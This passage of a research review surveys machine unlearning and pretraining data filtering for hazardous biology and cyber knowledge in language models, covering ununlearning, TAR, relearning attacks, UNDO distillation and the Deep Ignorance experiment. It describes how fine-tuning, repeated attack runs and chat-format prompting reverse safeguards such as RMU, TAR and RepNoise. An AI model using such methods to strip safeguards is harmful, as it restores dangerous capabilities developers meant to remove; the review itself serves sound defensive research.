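In words: with the right context in front of it, the unlearned model deals with the forbidden material much as the original did.

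Their other example is closer to the real worry but less convincing. A developer deletes every use of the word "bomb" from the training data. A user then describes a substance with the relevant properties under another name, and the model works out a recipe from the chemistry it still has. But a developer who deleted only the word had hardly removed the knowledge. Shumailov and colleagues would reply that the chemistry has to stay so that the model can help with high-school chemistry essays. Whether that reply works depends on how far beyond high-school chemistry a working recipe goes.

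### Which kind of filtering

Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers will need "content filtering", by which they mean screening users' queries and the model's responses while the model is in service. This is different from pretraining data filtering, which happens before the model exists.

The confusion matters because the argument in *UnUnlearning* counts against pretraining data filtering as much as against unlearning, so it gave developers no reason to prefer filtering. Ununlearning doesn't rely on anything left behind in the weights. *UnUnlearning* says that it defeats even exact unlearning, which guarantees a model indistinguishable from one retrained from scratch without the unwanted data. By the paper's account, a model that never saw a word about tigers is as good as unlearning can get, and it can still reason about tigers once somebody tells it what they are. The paper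 suggests that "instead of filtering out data" a developer might do better to teach the model that some knowledge is off limits, though it adds that a refusal can show a malicious user which recipes are worth pursuing.

Shumailov and colleagues acknowledge that screening queries and responses also has a weakness, because whether a question is dangerous often depends on its context. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, gives the example of asking which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher might ask this, and so might someone who wants a virus to escape the immune system. An attacker can also split a request that any filter would block into a series of such questions. Wybitul proposes that companies that run their own models answer such questions only for users with verified credentials, such as a biosafety certificate.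 He estimates that even a crude version, which required verification for everything about pathogens, would affect only 0.85% of queries.

### Removing information and suppressing outputs

By the time *UnUnlearning* appeared, policy documents already covered unlearning. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), written for governments, said that unlearning "can help to remove certain undesirable capabilities", including help with biological and chemical weapons. It also said that current methods often fail, and that a good one should withstand attempts to extract the knowledge, unfamiliar situations such as foreign languages, and small amounts of fine-tuning, but it did not list the case where a user supplies the knowledge.

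In December 2024, more than thirty researchers in machine learning, law and policy answered that claim in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024). They argue that people use the word "unlearning" for two different goals. *Removal* eliminates the influence of chosen training data on the weights, and the sure way to do it is to train a new model without the data. *Suppression* makes unwanted outputs less likely, either by modifying the trained model or by putting filters around it. Under this division, RMU and most other methods called unlearning in language models are suppression, while pretraining data filtering is removal.

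Suppressing an output can leave the information in the weights, as the fine-tuning experiments had shown. A model can also still produce the unwanted output after the information has been removed from its training data, and Bogen and colleagues give two examples. The first is CommonCanvas, an image generator whose developers trained it only on images with Creative Commons licences. It can still draw a recognisable Mickey Mouse, because the training set included people's holiday photographs from Disney World. The removal was incomplete in this case, and a stricter filter might have caught the photographs. In the second example, a developer retrains a model without any data about a particular person. A user types in that person's address and demographic details, and the model infers something about their health from what it learned about similar people. A stricter filter on that person's data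 would not help, because the training set already contained none.

They apply the same reasoning to weapons. A developer can delete the molecular structure of the smallpox virus from a training set, but formulas for toxic molecules can be derived from a high-school chemistry curriculum, which few developers would delete. They also cite ununlearning directly, but their agreement with Shumailov and colleagues is not independent confirmation, since five of the nine people who wrote *UnUnlearning* also worked on this paper.

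Bogen and colleagues also point out that developers cannot filter the inputs and outputs of an open-weight model, so the remedy that Shumailov and colleagues recommend is unavailable where developers most need one.

### What the attacker must already have

The formula and the examples in *UnUnlearning* describe different attacks. In the formula, the prompt contains the removed knowledge itself, while in the tiger and bomb examples it contains only a definition, and the model derives the rest.

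Someone who pastes a dangerous protocol into a prompt already has the protocol. If the protocol states the removed facts in full, the model's weights add no information about them. In the fine-tuning experiments, by contrast, the weights supplied information the attacker lacked.

A novice may have a document that he can't follow, though. Bogen and colleagues imagine a user who got a recipe for a toxic molecule elsewhere and asks a model to explain the difficult parts. They also imagine a user who knows everything except the details of a single reaction that is harmless on its own. In both cases the model helps, and removing the recipe from its training data would not have prevented that. They mention the objection that a search engine might have helped as much, but set it aside. Neither paper measures how much a model helps someone who already has such a document, so the argument shows that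 removal leaves some danger, but not how much.

Removal still makes the attacker's task harder. The attacker has to know that a suitable document exists, find it, and recognise that it is the right one, whereas a model with the knowledge intact could have provided the information directly. A search tool attached to the model reduces that work, so Shumailov and colleagues have good reason to count retrievable documents as part of a model's knowledge. When O'Brien and colleagues tested filtered models in August 2025, they included this case by putting hazardous text in the prompt.

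Imperfect unlearning may even protect better than perfect removal when a user pastes hazardous information into the prompt. Shumailov and colleagues assumed it could only do worse, but *Forget to Know, Remember to Use* (2025) found that leading unlearning methods often leave a model unable to use the removed information even when the prompt contains the correct answer. The paper treats this as a defect, since ordinary users want a model that can use what they give it, and modifies several methods to restore the ability. For hazardous knowledge, the defect would be useful. RMU could plausibly have it, because hazardous text in the prompt triggers the noise that RMU trained into the model. This protection would probably not stop an attacker for long, since Łucki and colleagues got past the noise by disguising the words that trigger it.

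### When the model can derive the rest

This version of the argument is more worrying if it works, because an attacker who supplies only premises needs to know less. It requires that the model can reason from those premises to the forbidden conclusion, and that the developer cannot remove the other knowledge the conclusion depends on without losing too much else.

Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024) give experimental evidence for the second requirement in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*. They taught four models 700 facts about a hundred fictional people, including 400 about family relationships. One fact was that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross. Even if a model unlearns this fact, the fact still follows from two others, that Wyatt's father is Xavier Ross and that Camila's husband is Xavier Ross. Wu and colleagues call a fact *deeply* unlearned only if nobody can deduce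 it from what the model retains. Deeply unlearning a single fact can require removing more than ten others.

Wu and colleagues tried four unlearning methods on 55 facts, one fact at a time. No method removed at least 80% of the facts needed to block the deductions while keeping at least 80% of the other facts. Gradient ascent on Llama-2-7B came closest. When it removed at least 80% of the needed facts, it kept 77% of the others on average, so unlearning one family relationship also removed nearly a quarter of the model's other knowledge about these people. The experiment has two limits. The models had learned the facts by fine-tuning, which may store them differently from pretraining. Wu and colleagues also worked out the deductions with a set of 48 logical rules instead of asking the models to make them.

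*Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, September 2026) repeated the idea with much larger models and with facts about Harry Potter that the models already knew. For each of 100 facts, the researchers searched for the chains of other facts that imply it. They then compared removing the fact alone, with every supporting fact they had found, and with a small selection that cuts each chain at one point. The table shows their results for NPO, the relative of gradient ascent, with extra training to protect other knowledge. A forgetting score of 1 means that unlearning broke every chain they tested. The other columns give the share of questions on nearby facts that the model still answered as before.

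| What they removed | Gemma4-31B: forgetting | Gemma4-31B: nearby facts | Qwen3.5-27B: forgetting | Qwen3.5-27B: nearby facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The fact alone | 0.39 | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.95 |
| The fact and all supporting facts | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.61 |
| The fact and a selection | 0.58 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.89 |

Selecting the facts carefully helped a good deal on Qwen and less on Gemma. MMLU scores, which measure general knowledge, barely changed in any row, so the damage was to neighbouring facts, much as RMU had damaged harmless virology. The method also weakened as the list grew. Averaged over five unlearning methods on Qwen, the forgetting score dropped from 0.99 for 50 facts to 0.73 for 200, and a hazardous subject contains far more than 200 facts.

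In 2024 it was less clear whether models could make the derivation. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) studied a version of the problem that applies directly to filtered training data, in which a model infers a censored fact from hints scattered across the documents that remain. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on thousands of distances between "City 50337" and known cities, all at least 2,000 kilometres away from it. The model could then say that the city was Paris and answer questions about its food, though no single document revealed this. But the ability was unreliable, and when Treutlein and colleagues instead put up to 200 of the same documents in the prompt, GPT-3.5 essentially failed on the cities and on two of the other four tasks. This failure is only weak evidence against ununlearning in current models, because GPT-3.5 was already an old model and they hadn't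 let it reason step by step.

Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, extended the worry to hazardous subjects. They distinguish knowledge, such as a particular fact, from capabilities, which come from combining many pieces of knowledge, and they suggest that a model could rebuild a security exploit from basic programming concepts. They did not test this, but it is plausible for cybersecurity, because an exploit follows from how software works and any model that programs well already knows most of what it needs to derive one. Biology is probably different. Much of virology is a record of what particular experiments found, and a model is unlikely to work out from a general textbook which mutation makes a virus spread more easily. Removing those findings should therefore be harder to undo than removing exploits, at least for a user who doesn't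 have the papers.

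## Late 2024 to mid-2025: attempts to repair unlearning

Even perfect unlearning would not stop a user from supplying the removed knowledge in a prompt, but the methods of 2024 were far from perfect. Several groups worked on the more immediate problem of making unlearning survive fine-tuning. Their goal was *tamper resistance*, meaning that undoing a safeguard should take a lot of fine-tuning or other modification.

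### TAR: rehearsing the attack

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, simulated the attacker during training. Several of them had also worked on WMDP and RMU. Their method, Tampering Attack Resistance or TAR, begins with ordinary unlearning that resembles RMU. It then repeats the following cycle 750 times:

1. Copy the model and fine-tune the copy for 64 steps, as an attacker would. (A step is one update of the weights on one batch of text.)
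2. Measure how well the attacked copy now handles hazardous text.
3. Change the original model's weights so that the same attack would work less well next time.
4. In the same update, train on retain text to preserve the model's other abilities.

If $\theta$ is the model's weights and $\text{attack}(\theta)$ the weights after a simulated attack, training minimises

$$\lambda_{\text{TR}}\cdot\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\cdot\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta).$$

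The first term, averaged over a set of simulated attacks, is low when the safeguard still holds after an attack. The second is low when the model still does well on retain text. In the biology experiments, the first term had four times the weight of the second.

The third step of the cycle is hard to do exactly, because a change to the starting weights alters all 64 steps of the attack. Tamirisa and colleagues used a shortcut from earlier research, treating the attack as a fixed shift in the weights. They computed the best correction for the attacked copy and applied it to the original.

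They also found that the choice of $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}$ mattered a great deal. Earlier work had trained models to make the attacker's error as large as possible. When they tried this, the error rose sharply in the first few steps of an attack but was low again later, so the attacker only had to keep going. They instead trained the model to remain uncertain after an attack, spreading its probability evenly over the possible next tokens of a hazardous text. With this objective, the simulated attacks eventually failed at every step.

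They tested TAR on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with 26 fine-tuning attacks for biology and 24 each for chemistry and cybersecurity, most of them 500 steps long. The table gives the percentage accuracy on WMDP before the attacks and the average after them.

| Subject | Original model | RMU: before → after attacks | TAR: before → after attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5 | 31.2 → 64.9 | 28.1 → 35.2 |
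| Chemistry | 47.8 | 27.5 → 46.0 | 28.4 → 27.1 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 29.5 → 42.2 | 23.6 → 28.6 |

TAR had solved most of the problem if these averages were a fair measure. In the first version of the paper, Tamirisa and colleagues claimed resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps. But TAR reduced accuracy on the unrelated subjects of MMLU by 10.6 points on average, whereas RMU reduced it by no more than 1.5 points in any of the three experiments. The researchers also acknowledged that TAR was less reliable against attacks unlike those used in its training, including fine-tuning that changes only a small set of added weights.

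### The same attacks, run again

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), at Princeton and Google, soon tested the claim in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They used the original code to repeat three of the original attacks on the biology model that Tamirisa and colleagues had released. Each attack fine-tuned the model on the forget set for 1,000 steps, and they ran each one five times with different random seeds.

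Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and that the third raised the WMDP biology score to about 45%. For each of the three attacks, the best of the five new runs scored above 60%, close to the model's score before unlearning. The published numbers were within the range of the new ones, but results for the same attack varied widely from run to run.

This variation helps the attacker, who can try again and keep the best result. If a single run works with probability $p$, at least one of $n$ runs works with probability $1-(1-p)^n$. An attack that works one time in five would succeed at least once in ten tries with probability $1 - 0.8^{10}$, or 89%.

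An average over many attacks hides the ones that succeed. Qi and colleagues point out that 20 of the 28 biology attacks in the first version of the TAR paper were the same kind of fine-tuning on the same dataset with different settings. A defence that stops most of those 20 gets a good average, but an open-weight model's safety depends on the most successful attack.

They then investigated why TAR sometimes worked. When an attack failed, the model's error had jumped in the first few steps of fine-tuning because the updates to its weights were enormous, and this probably damaged the model. TAR therefore seems to have made fine-tuning unstable at the start without removing the knowledge. Tamirisa and colleagues had changed their objective to avoid a similar fault. A small adjustment that stabilized early training restored most of the biology score in every run.

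Fine-tuning on TAR's own retain set, which excluded the hazardous material, also restored most of the score. The retain set could hardly have taught the model the missing answers, and neither could the ten general biology samples that undid RMU's unlearning.

The first biology model that Tamirisa and colleagues released scored about 25% on the standard version of WMDP. Without any fine-tuning, Qi and colleagues raised the score above 45% by putting the same questions in Llama's ordinary chat format and reading the answer from the full reply instead of the letter probabilities. A later release fixed this but responded poorly to harmless biology questions.

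RepNoise, which pushes a model's activations on harmful requests towards noise, did no better. Its developers had reported that it survived fine-tuning on 10,000 harmful examples, but Qi and colleagues reversed much of its effect by fine-tuning on 100 harmless ones.

Qi and colleagues write that some of these defences may still make attacks harder, but they recommend narrower claims about them, similar to the ratings for safes. A TL-15 rating means that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. It doesn't cover other tools or longer attempts.

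### Making the forgetting less fragile

TAR has to simulate a whole attack in each cycle. In *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025) proposed an approach that requires less computation and is based on the shape of the loss. They first used NPO, which had withstood most of the earlier attacks better than RMU, to unlearn WMDP biology from Zephyr-7B. They then reversed the unlearning with a single pass over as few as 20 to 60 samples from the forget set.

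Unlearning finds weights at which the forget loss $\ell_f$ is low, which here means that the model does badly on hazardous text. Fine-tuning moves the weights away from that point. If the loss rises steeply nearby, a small move is enough to bring the knowledge back. Fan and colleagues therefore look for a point where the loss stays low in every direction, up to a distance $\rho$:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\rho}\;\ell_f(\theta+\delta) + \lambda\,\ell_r(\theta),$$

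where $\delta$ is the attacker's change to the weights and $\ell_r$ is the loss on retain text. For small changes, $\ell_f(\theta+\delta)$ is roughly $\ell_f(\theta) + \delta^{\top}\nabla\ell_f(\theta)$. The worst change of length $\rho$ points straight up the slope, so

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\rho}\ell_f(\theta+\delta)\approx \ell_f(\theta)+\rho\,\lVert\nabla\ell_f(\theta)\rVert.$$

This in effect adds a penalty for steepness. Suppose two sets of weights both have a forget loss of 1, but the slope is 5 at one and 0.5 at the other. With $\rho = 0.1$, the penalised losses are 1.5 and 1.05, so training favours the set with the smaller slope. The technique, *sharpness-aware minimisation*, already existed as a way to help models generalise. It takes one extra gradient computation per step, far less than a simulated 64-step attack.

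Fan and colleagues report that this and related smoothing techniques consistently made unlearning harder to reverse on WMDP and on MUSE, a benchmark for removing copyrighted text, and also helped against jailbreaks. The method's weakness is that it protects against small changes to the unlearned weights, those with $\lVert\delta\rVert\le\rho$, but an attacker can make larger ones.

A later comparison in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) supports this. It tested several methods on small models after 40 and then 500 steps of fine-tuning on the forget set. Sharpness-aware unlearning and RepNoise both did much worse under the stronger attacks. The models were much smaller than Zephyr and the knowledge was harmless, so the step counts don't apply directly to WMDP.

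### What retraining from scratch does differently

These tests lacked a proper control because nobody working on WMDP had a version of Llama or Zephyr retrained without the unwanted data. Image classifiers are small enough to retrain, and Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues used them in *From Dormant to Deleted* (NeurIPS 2025) to compare unlearned models directly with retrained ones.

Their main experiments used CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 training photographs in ten classes, such as airplanes. They chose 500 atypical airplanes as the forget set. A classifier can recognise an ordinary airplane whether or not it was trained on that photograph, so a test can't measure whether the photograph has been forgotten. It can reliably recognise an odd-looking airplane only if it was trained on that photograph. A classifier retrained without the 500 got just under half of them right.

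Siddiqui and colleagues then applied a range of unlearning methods to a classifier trained on all the photographs. One was Circuit Breaking, a safeguard also used on language models, which scrambles a model's activations when they represent targeted content. Several methods passed the usual test for unlearning by lowering accuracy on the forgotten airplanes to about 50%, close to the retrained model's.

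The researchers next fine-tuned all the models on the retain set, which contained none of the forgotten photographs. For Circuit Breaking and several other methods, accuracy on the forgotten airplanes rose to nearly 100%, while the retrained model stayed at about 50%. Since all the models had the same further training, the retain set can't have supplied the missing information, which must have remained in the unlearned models.

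The result was similar when the 500 atypical photographs came from all ten classes. It doesn't extend to typical photographs, for the reason above, and remembering a single photograph is very different from knowing virology. But the experiment includes the control that the WMDP tests lacked, and its result agrees with what Qi and colleagues found when they fine-tuned TAR on retain data. Siddiqui and colleagues also applied TAR as a second stage after other unlearning methods, and it gave the classifiers no extra protection.

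They found that unlearning was generally harder to reverse when it had moved the model's weights further, which offered a clue to the cause. The methods that were easiest to reverse had barely moved the weights.

A second measurement partly supports this. It is the accuracy of mixtures $(1-m)\theta_0 + m\theta_1$ of the original model $\theta_0$ and the new model $\theta_1$, for values of $m$ between 0 and 1. Accuracy collapsed partway between the original and the retrained model, so the two were separate solutions to the task, but it did not collapse between the original and the easily reversed models. Distance predicted how easily unlearning could be reversed better than this measurement did.

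Siddiqui and colleagues used this to design more resistant methods. One adds random noise to all the weights and then fine-tunes on retain data. Another trains the model's weights to move away from their original values. Both resisted relearning much better than existing methods, but the most resistant methods also had the lowest accuracy on new photographs.

Unlearning was attractive because it required only a small change to a finished model and little compute, but fine-tuning reversed small changes. Larger changes worked better but destroyed more of what the original training had achieved, which the developer then had to restore with further training. The most extreme change is to discard the old weights and train a new model that never sees the unwanted data, so these results pointed towards pretraining.

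### Distilling an unlearned model

Lee and colleagues tried to stop just short of that limit. They used *distillation*, which trains a "student" model to reproduce the probabilities that a "teacher" model assigns to each possible next token. AI companies already use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their models.

The researchers first tested whether training a model to behave as if it lacked certain knowledge would remove that knowledge. They trained a model with 100 million weights on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and a second model on the English alone. Korean was the knowledge to remove, so the English-only model represented the ideal result of unlearning. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only one on text in both languages until their outputs almost matched.

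Lee and colleagues trained a model that knew English and Korean to imitate the outputs of an English-only model. An unlearning method that works on outputs can at best make them match those of a model that never learned the material. Yet when they fine-tuned both models on Korean for up to 500 steps, the bilingual model picked the language up again much faster. They also trained a student with random starting weights to imitate the English-only model, and it learned Korean about as slowly as its teacher. The two students had behaved almost identically before the fine-tuning, but had started from different weights. A second experiment, meant to remove multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction, had the same outcome.

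A developer removing knowledge doesn't have an ideal model to copy, so Lee and colleagues used an ordinary unlearned model as the teacher. The teacher only has to suppress the knowledge well enough that a student can't learn it from the teacher's outputs. They tried three unlearning methods, including RMU, and each time a randomly initialized student resisted relearning better than its teacher, sometimes nearly as well as a model trained on filtered data. Results were worse when the teacher was poor. In the arithmetic experiment, RMU left the teacher with 62% accuracy on the skills to keep and 6.8% on those to remove, compared with 80% and 1.3% for a method that trains the model to be maximally uncertain on the text it should forget.

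Training a student from nothing is expensive, so they also developed a version that keeps part of the old weights. They call it UNDO, for Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs:

1. *Unlearn.* Apply a standard method to get a model with weights $\theta_{\text{suppressed}}$, which will be the teacher.
2. *Add noise.* Make a damaged copy with weights $(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}} + \alpha\beta N$, where $N$ is random noise of the kind used to start training a new model.
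3. *Distil.* Train the damaged copy to imitate the teacher until it recovers at least 95% of the teacher's performance on retain text, or has gone through the training data once.

$\alpha$ controls how much of the old model remains in the copy. At 0 nothing changes, and with $\alpha$ and $\beta$ both at 1 the copy is entirely random. Lee and colleagues used $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.1$ in their comparisons, which shrinks each weight to 40% of its value and scales the noise by 0.06. More damage made the model more resistant to relearning but took longer to repair. For Korean, the tradeoff between resistance and repair time was roughly linear and began with small amounts of damage. For arithmetic, resistance improved meaningfully only when $\alpha$ was 0.55 or more.

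They report that UNDO, at its strongest setting, produced a model as robust as one retrained on perfectly filtered data, with 60–80% of the computation and labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data. The computation figure is probably too low, because they measured it in training steps, which leaves out the computation needed to run the teacher alongside the student. By the usual rule of thumb, a teacher of the same size adds about a third to the computation in each step. If the batches were the same size, 60–80% of the steps would therefore take 80–107% of the computation.

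The evidence on hazardous knowledge is also weaker. For WMDP, Lee and colleagues used Gemma-2-2B, an open-weight model from Google, with a mild setting that shrank the weights by a quarter and added no noise. UNDO made both RMU and the uncertainty method harder to reverse in biology and cybersecurity. But it also lowered MMLU scores by 4.88% on average, and other methods achieved a similar balance between robustness and general knowledge. Lee and colleagues attribute these results to too little distillation. Their resources limited them to text equal to only 0.015% of Gemma's pretraining corpus, compared with 20–35% in the other experiments. This is plausible, but they had no larger run to confirm it and no filtered version of Gemma for comparison.

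### Filtering by another route?

One objection to distilling an unlearned model is that it amounts to a more complicated form of data filtering. An RMU model produces noise on hazardous text, so a student that imitates it learns nothing useful from that text, much as if a filter had removed it. The unlearned model is acting as a very large classifier. A developer could instead train a small classifier on the same labelled examples and skip the text it flags.

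Lee and colleagues defend their approach mainly on the grounds that it needs less labelling than filtering. They say filtering requires a label for every document in the pretraining corpus, which is often infeasible, whereas unlearning needs a small labelled sample and distillation can use unlabelled text. But filtering also needs only a small labelled sample, to train a classifier that labels the rest automatically. The 0.01% is a saving only over labelling by hand, which is impractical for trillions of tokens.

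Unlearning lets a developer check the result earlier than filtering does. The developer can test the unlearned teacher, adjust it and test it again before distillation, but can measure a filter's effect on a model's abilities only after pretraining. Earlier testing is useful when a dangerous ability comes from a combination of documents that each look harmless. The advantage is limited, though, because a teacher can pass a test of hazardous knowledge and still reveal some of that knowledge in its predictions on the distillation text.

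Even if UNDO succeeded completely, the resulting model would still have the limits of a retrained model. In January 2025, Barez and colleagues had distinguished between knowledge and capabilities. By that distinction, unlearning helps safety most when the danger lies in specific facts, and much less when it lies in a general skill such as programming.

Distillation after unlearning could still make sense for a company with a finished model, especially if it was going to distil the model anyway. A company planning a new model would pay for pretraining and most of another training run if it used UNDO, but only for pretraining and sorting the text if it used filtering. In June 2025, Lee and colleagues still called precise filtering at pretraining scale impractical, as Deeb and Roger had the year before, and neither group had tried it on a corpus of that size.

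## August 2025: the Deep Ignorance experiment

In August 2025, O'Brien and colleagues published *Deep Ignorance*, which tested filtering hazardous knowledge out of pretraining data. They worked at EleutherAI, a non-profit that trains and openly releases language models; the UK AI Security Institute, a government body; and the University of Oxford. They removed text related to dangerous biology from a web corpus, pretrained several models on the rest, and then attacked those models with many of the methods that had defeated unlearning.

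The experiment also included a control that earlier work on WMDP had lacked. O'Brien's team trained an unfiltered model and several filtered ones with the same design, settings and amount of text, so any difference between the models comes from the data or from ordinary variation between training runs.

O'Brien and colleagues say this took so long because most academic and non-profit groups could not afford pretraining. Companies could, but competition and the risk of copyright lawsuits discouraged them from describing their training data. All the pretraining for this project ran under a $476,000 computing contract.

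### From web page to training corpus

The team needed examples of what to remove and took them from WMDP. Li and colleagues had collected 24,453 papers on hazardous topics as a forget set for biology and 66,360 papers on general biology as a retain set.

The team built a blocklist from the first collection. Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, extracted technical terms from 15,231 of the hazardous papers, then in a second pass classified whether each term, taken alone, related to biological risk. To remove terms that were too common in general biology, the researchers kept only those for which hazardous papers made up at least 40% of the occurrences. This left 6,178 terms, ranging from narrow ones such as "filoviruses", the family that includes Ebola, to broad ones such as "bioinformatics" and "vertebrate cells", which could appear almost anywhere in the life sciences.

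In the full pipeline, a document goes through these steps:

1. A program searches the document for blocklist terms. If it finds fewer than two, the document stays in the corpus. About 92% of the web documents got through at this point.
2. If the program finds two or more, it passes the document to a classifier. This is ModernBERT-Large, a small language model that the team had fine-tuned to recognise hazardous biology.
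3. The classifier splits a long document into chunks and gives each one a probability of being hazardous. If any chunk scores above 0.0105, the document goes. Otherwise it returns to the corpus.

In the team's illustration, a sentence about Albert Camus passes the first step. Advice to cover your cough to avoid spreading pathogens and a list of steps for creating a pathogen both go to the classifier, which keeps the advice and removes the list.

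Research papers look very different from most web pages, so a classifier trained only on papers might have missed the same facts in another form. So the team had a Llama model rewrite papers as lectures, articles and exams. The team also had Llama label about 75,000 web documents that the blocklist had flagged. In all, the classifier learned from 198,184 documents.

The two main filters, confusingly named the *Strong Filter* and the *Weak Filter*, were identical in pretraining. Both removed every document with two or more blocklist terms, or 8.42% of the total, so both models were trained without the same roughly 34 million web documents. The filters differed only in the final annealing stage, the last eleventh of training. The Strong Filter applied the same blocklist rule and removed 9.36% of documents, while the Weak Filter used the classifier and removed 4.96%.

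All this took little computation. Training one model required about

$$C = 8.32\,P\,D = 8.32 \times (6.86\times10^{9}) \times (5.50\times10^{11}) \approx 3.14\times10^{22}$$

arithmetic operations, where $P$ is the number of weights, $D$ is the number of training tokens, and 8.32 is the number of operations per weight and token that the team measured in its own runs. Building the classifier and applying the whole pipeline to both stages of training would take $2.62\times10^{20}$ operations, or 0.83% of that. The Weak Filter took 0.61%. (These figures leave out the keyword search, which runs on ordinary processors and costs next to nothing.)

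About half of the 0.83% was spent having Llama rewrite the papers, which a developer needs to do only once. Running the classifier over the flagged text used about a quarter of one per cent of training compute. The compute needed for filtering depends on the amount of text, not on the size of the model trained on it, so its share should shrink as models grow. For a model with ten times as many weights and the same corpus, 0.83% would become 0.08%.

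### What went missing by mistake

On a test set of labelled documents, the blocklist caught 98% of the hazardous ones. Only 58% of the documents it caught were hazardous, and this fell to 44% when the test included web documents. The 98% may overstate how much hazardous text the blocklist catches, because the test was unlikely to include hazardous text that used words not on the list. The papers in the test came from the same collection as the keyword list, and the blocklist had already flagged all the web documents.

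The false alarms are easier to see. A random sample of what the Weak Filter removed from the annealing data includes a Wikipedia article on a college basketball tournament that ended early because of COVID-19, a news report on oil prices, and a programmer's question about how to protect .NET software from reverse engineering. Even the documents on the right subject are often ordinary medicine, such as a study of hepatitis B patients. The University of Oxford's announcement, *Study finds filtered data stops openly-available AI models from performing dangerous tasks*, incorrectly says the team removed "only the relevant materials".

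The team deliberately over-filtered to miss as little hazardous content as possible. Its threshold of 0.0105 removed documents even when the classifier's estimated probability of hazardous content was only about 1%. With a threshold of 0.5, the pipeline would have removed 2.02% of the annealing documents instead of 4.96%. O'Brien and colleagues regard better classifiers as a tractable engineering problem, and they are probably right. But the experiment removed a wide band of biology and medicine, so it provides little evidence about how narrow a filter can be before it lets hazardous knowledge through. The team also didn't measure how often the filters erred on the real corpus, because that would have required labelling a great many documents.

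### The models, and what they competed against

Each model had 6.9 billion weights and the same design as Pythia, an older family of EleutherAI models. Pretraining used 500 billion tokens from DCLM, a corpus of English web pages. Annealing added 50 billion more, half from the web and the rest from scientific papers, Wikipedia, and collections of questions and instructions. The team included more science than usual so that the unfiltered model would do well on WMDP. Filtering left less text, so the team repeated some of it to train the filtered models on a total of 550 billion tokens as well.

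These are weak models by the standards of 2025. The team trained only until the unfiltered model passed 50% on the WMDP biology questions, then used the rest of the budget on filters. The unfiltered model scored 52.8%, against 72.4% for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which is only slightly larger but had far more training. The team also left out the fine-tuning that turns a text predictor into an assistant, since its tests needed only single answers. So the experiment doesn't show how a filtered chatbot behaves, or whether the extra fine-tuning data would restore some of the filtered knowledge.

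For comparison, the team applied Circuit Breaking to the unfiltered model. This safeguard trains small add-on sets of weights at several layers. The weights are meant to leave activations unchanged on retain text but, on hazardous text, to turn them at right angles to the original activations so that later layers can't use them. RMU is similar but pushes the activations towards one fixed random direction. A second version of Circuit Breaking added *latent adversarial training*, in which a simulated attacker disturbs the model's activations to draw out unwanted answers, and the model learns to withhold them anyway.

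The team chose these methods because an earlier comparison by Che et al. had found Circuit Breaking the hardest safeguard to undo. The team left out TAR, which rehearses fine-tuning attacks during training, because it considered the method computationally demanding and delicate. Che et al. and Qi et al. had also both found that TAR resisted fine-tuning poorly and made the model less fluent. The team also considered TAR closely related to Circuit Breaking with latent adversarial training, which simulates attacks on the model's activations instead of its weights.

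Those reasons are fair, but the main baselines don't include RMU, the method that most of the work on WMDP had studied, or NPO, which had withstood some attacks better than RMU. The experiment therefore compares filtering with only one strong family of safeguards. In their announcement, O'Brien and colleagues left a broader comparison with unlearning methods to future work.

### Scores before any attack

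The table gives accuracy in per cent. The second row leaves out the questions that three other language models could answer from the options alone. In the cloze test, the options are never shown to the model together. PIQA tests common sense about physical objects. In LAMBADA, the model predicts the last word of a passage, and in HellaSwag, it chooses the most plausible continuation.

| Test | Unfiltered | Strong Filter | Weak Filter |
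|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio, all questions | 52.8 | 39.9 | 41.2 |
| WMDP-Bio, without guessable questions | 43.0 | 35.4 | 34.0 |
| WMDP-Bio, cloze | 36.3 | 24.4 | 26.8 |
| MMLU | 44.9 | 43.2 | 44.8 |
| PIQA | 76.4 | 75.7 | 76.9 |
| LAMBADA | 47.1 | 47.3 | 54.1 |
| HellaSwag | 55.8 | 55.9 | 55.8 |

On the cloze test, neither filtered model's score is clearly different from the 25% expected by chance. The test has 1,076 questions, which gives a standard error of about 1.3 points.

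The unfiltered model knew little to begin with, though. Its score of 36.3% means that it knew about 15% of the answers if it guessed at random on the rest, because $0.15 + 0.85 \times 0.25 \approx 0.36$. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 46.3% on the same test, which means it knew about 28% by the same calculation. Filtering removed the little this model would have known, but it's harder to say how well it would work on a model that would otherwise know much more.

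The multiple-choice scores stayed well above chance even without the guessable questions. Test-taking skill probably explains some of this, since the team discarded a question only if all three of the other models got it right. Real knowledge could also contribute, either from documents the filter missed or from general biology that rules out one or two of the options.

The team also tested whether the filtered models scored lower because the filters had removed quizzes along with the biology, leaving the models unfamiliar with the format. It fine-tuned the unfiltered and Weak Filter models on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice examples from MMLU's training data, excluding anything on the blocklist. Both models gained about two points on WMDP, and the gap between them stayed at ten points.

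Circuit Breaking did better than filtering on the multiple-choice questions but worse on the cloze test. A likely reason is that it disrupts the model whenever hazardous text appears, which impairs guessing as well as recall. A filtered model can still infer a plausible answer from the options, but it lacks the knowledge to answer without them.

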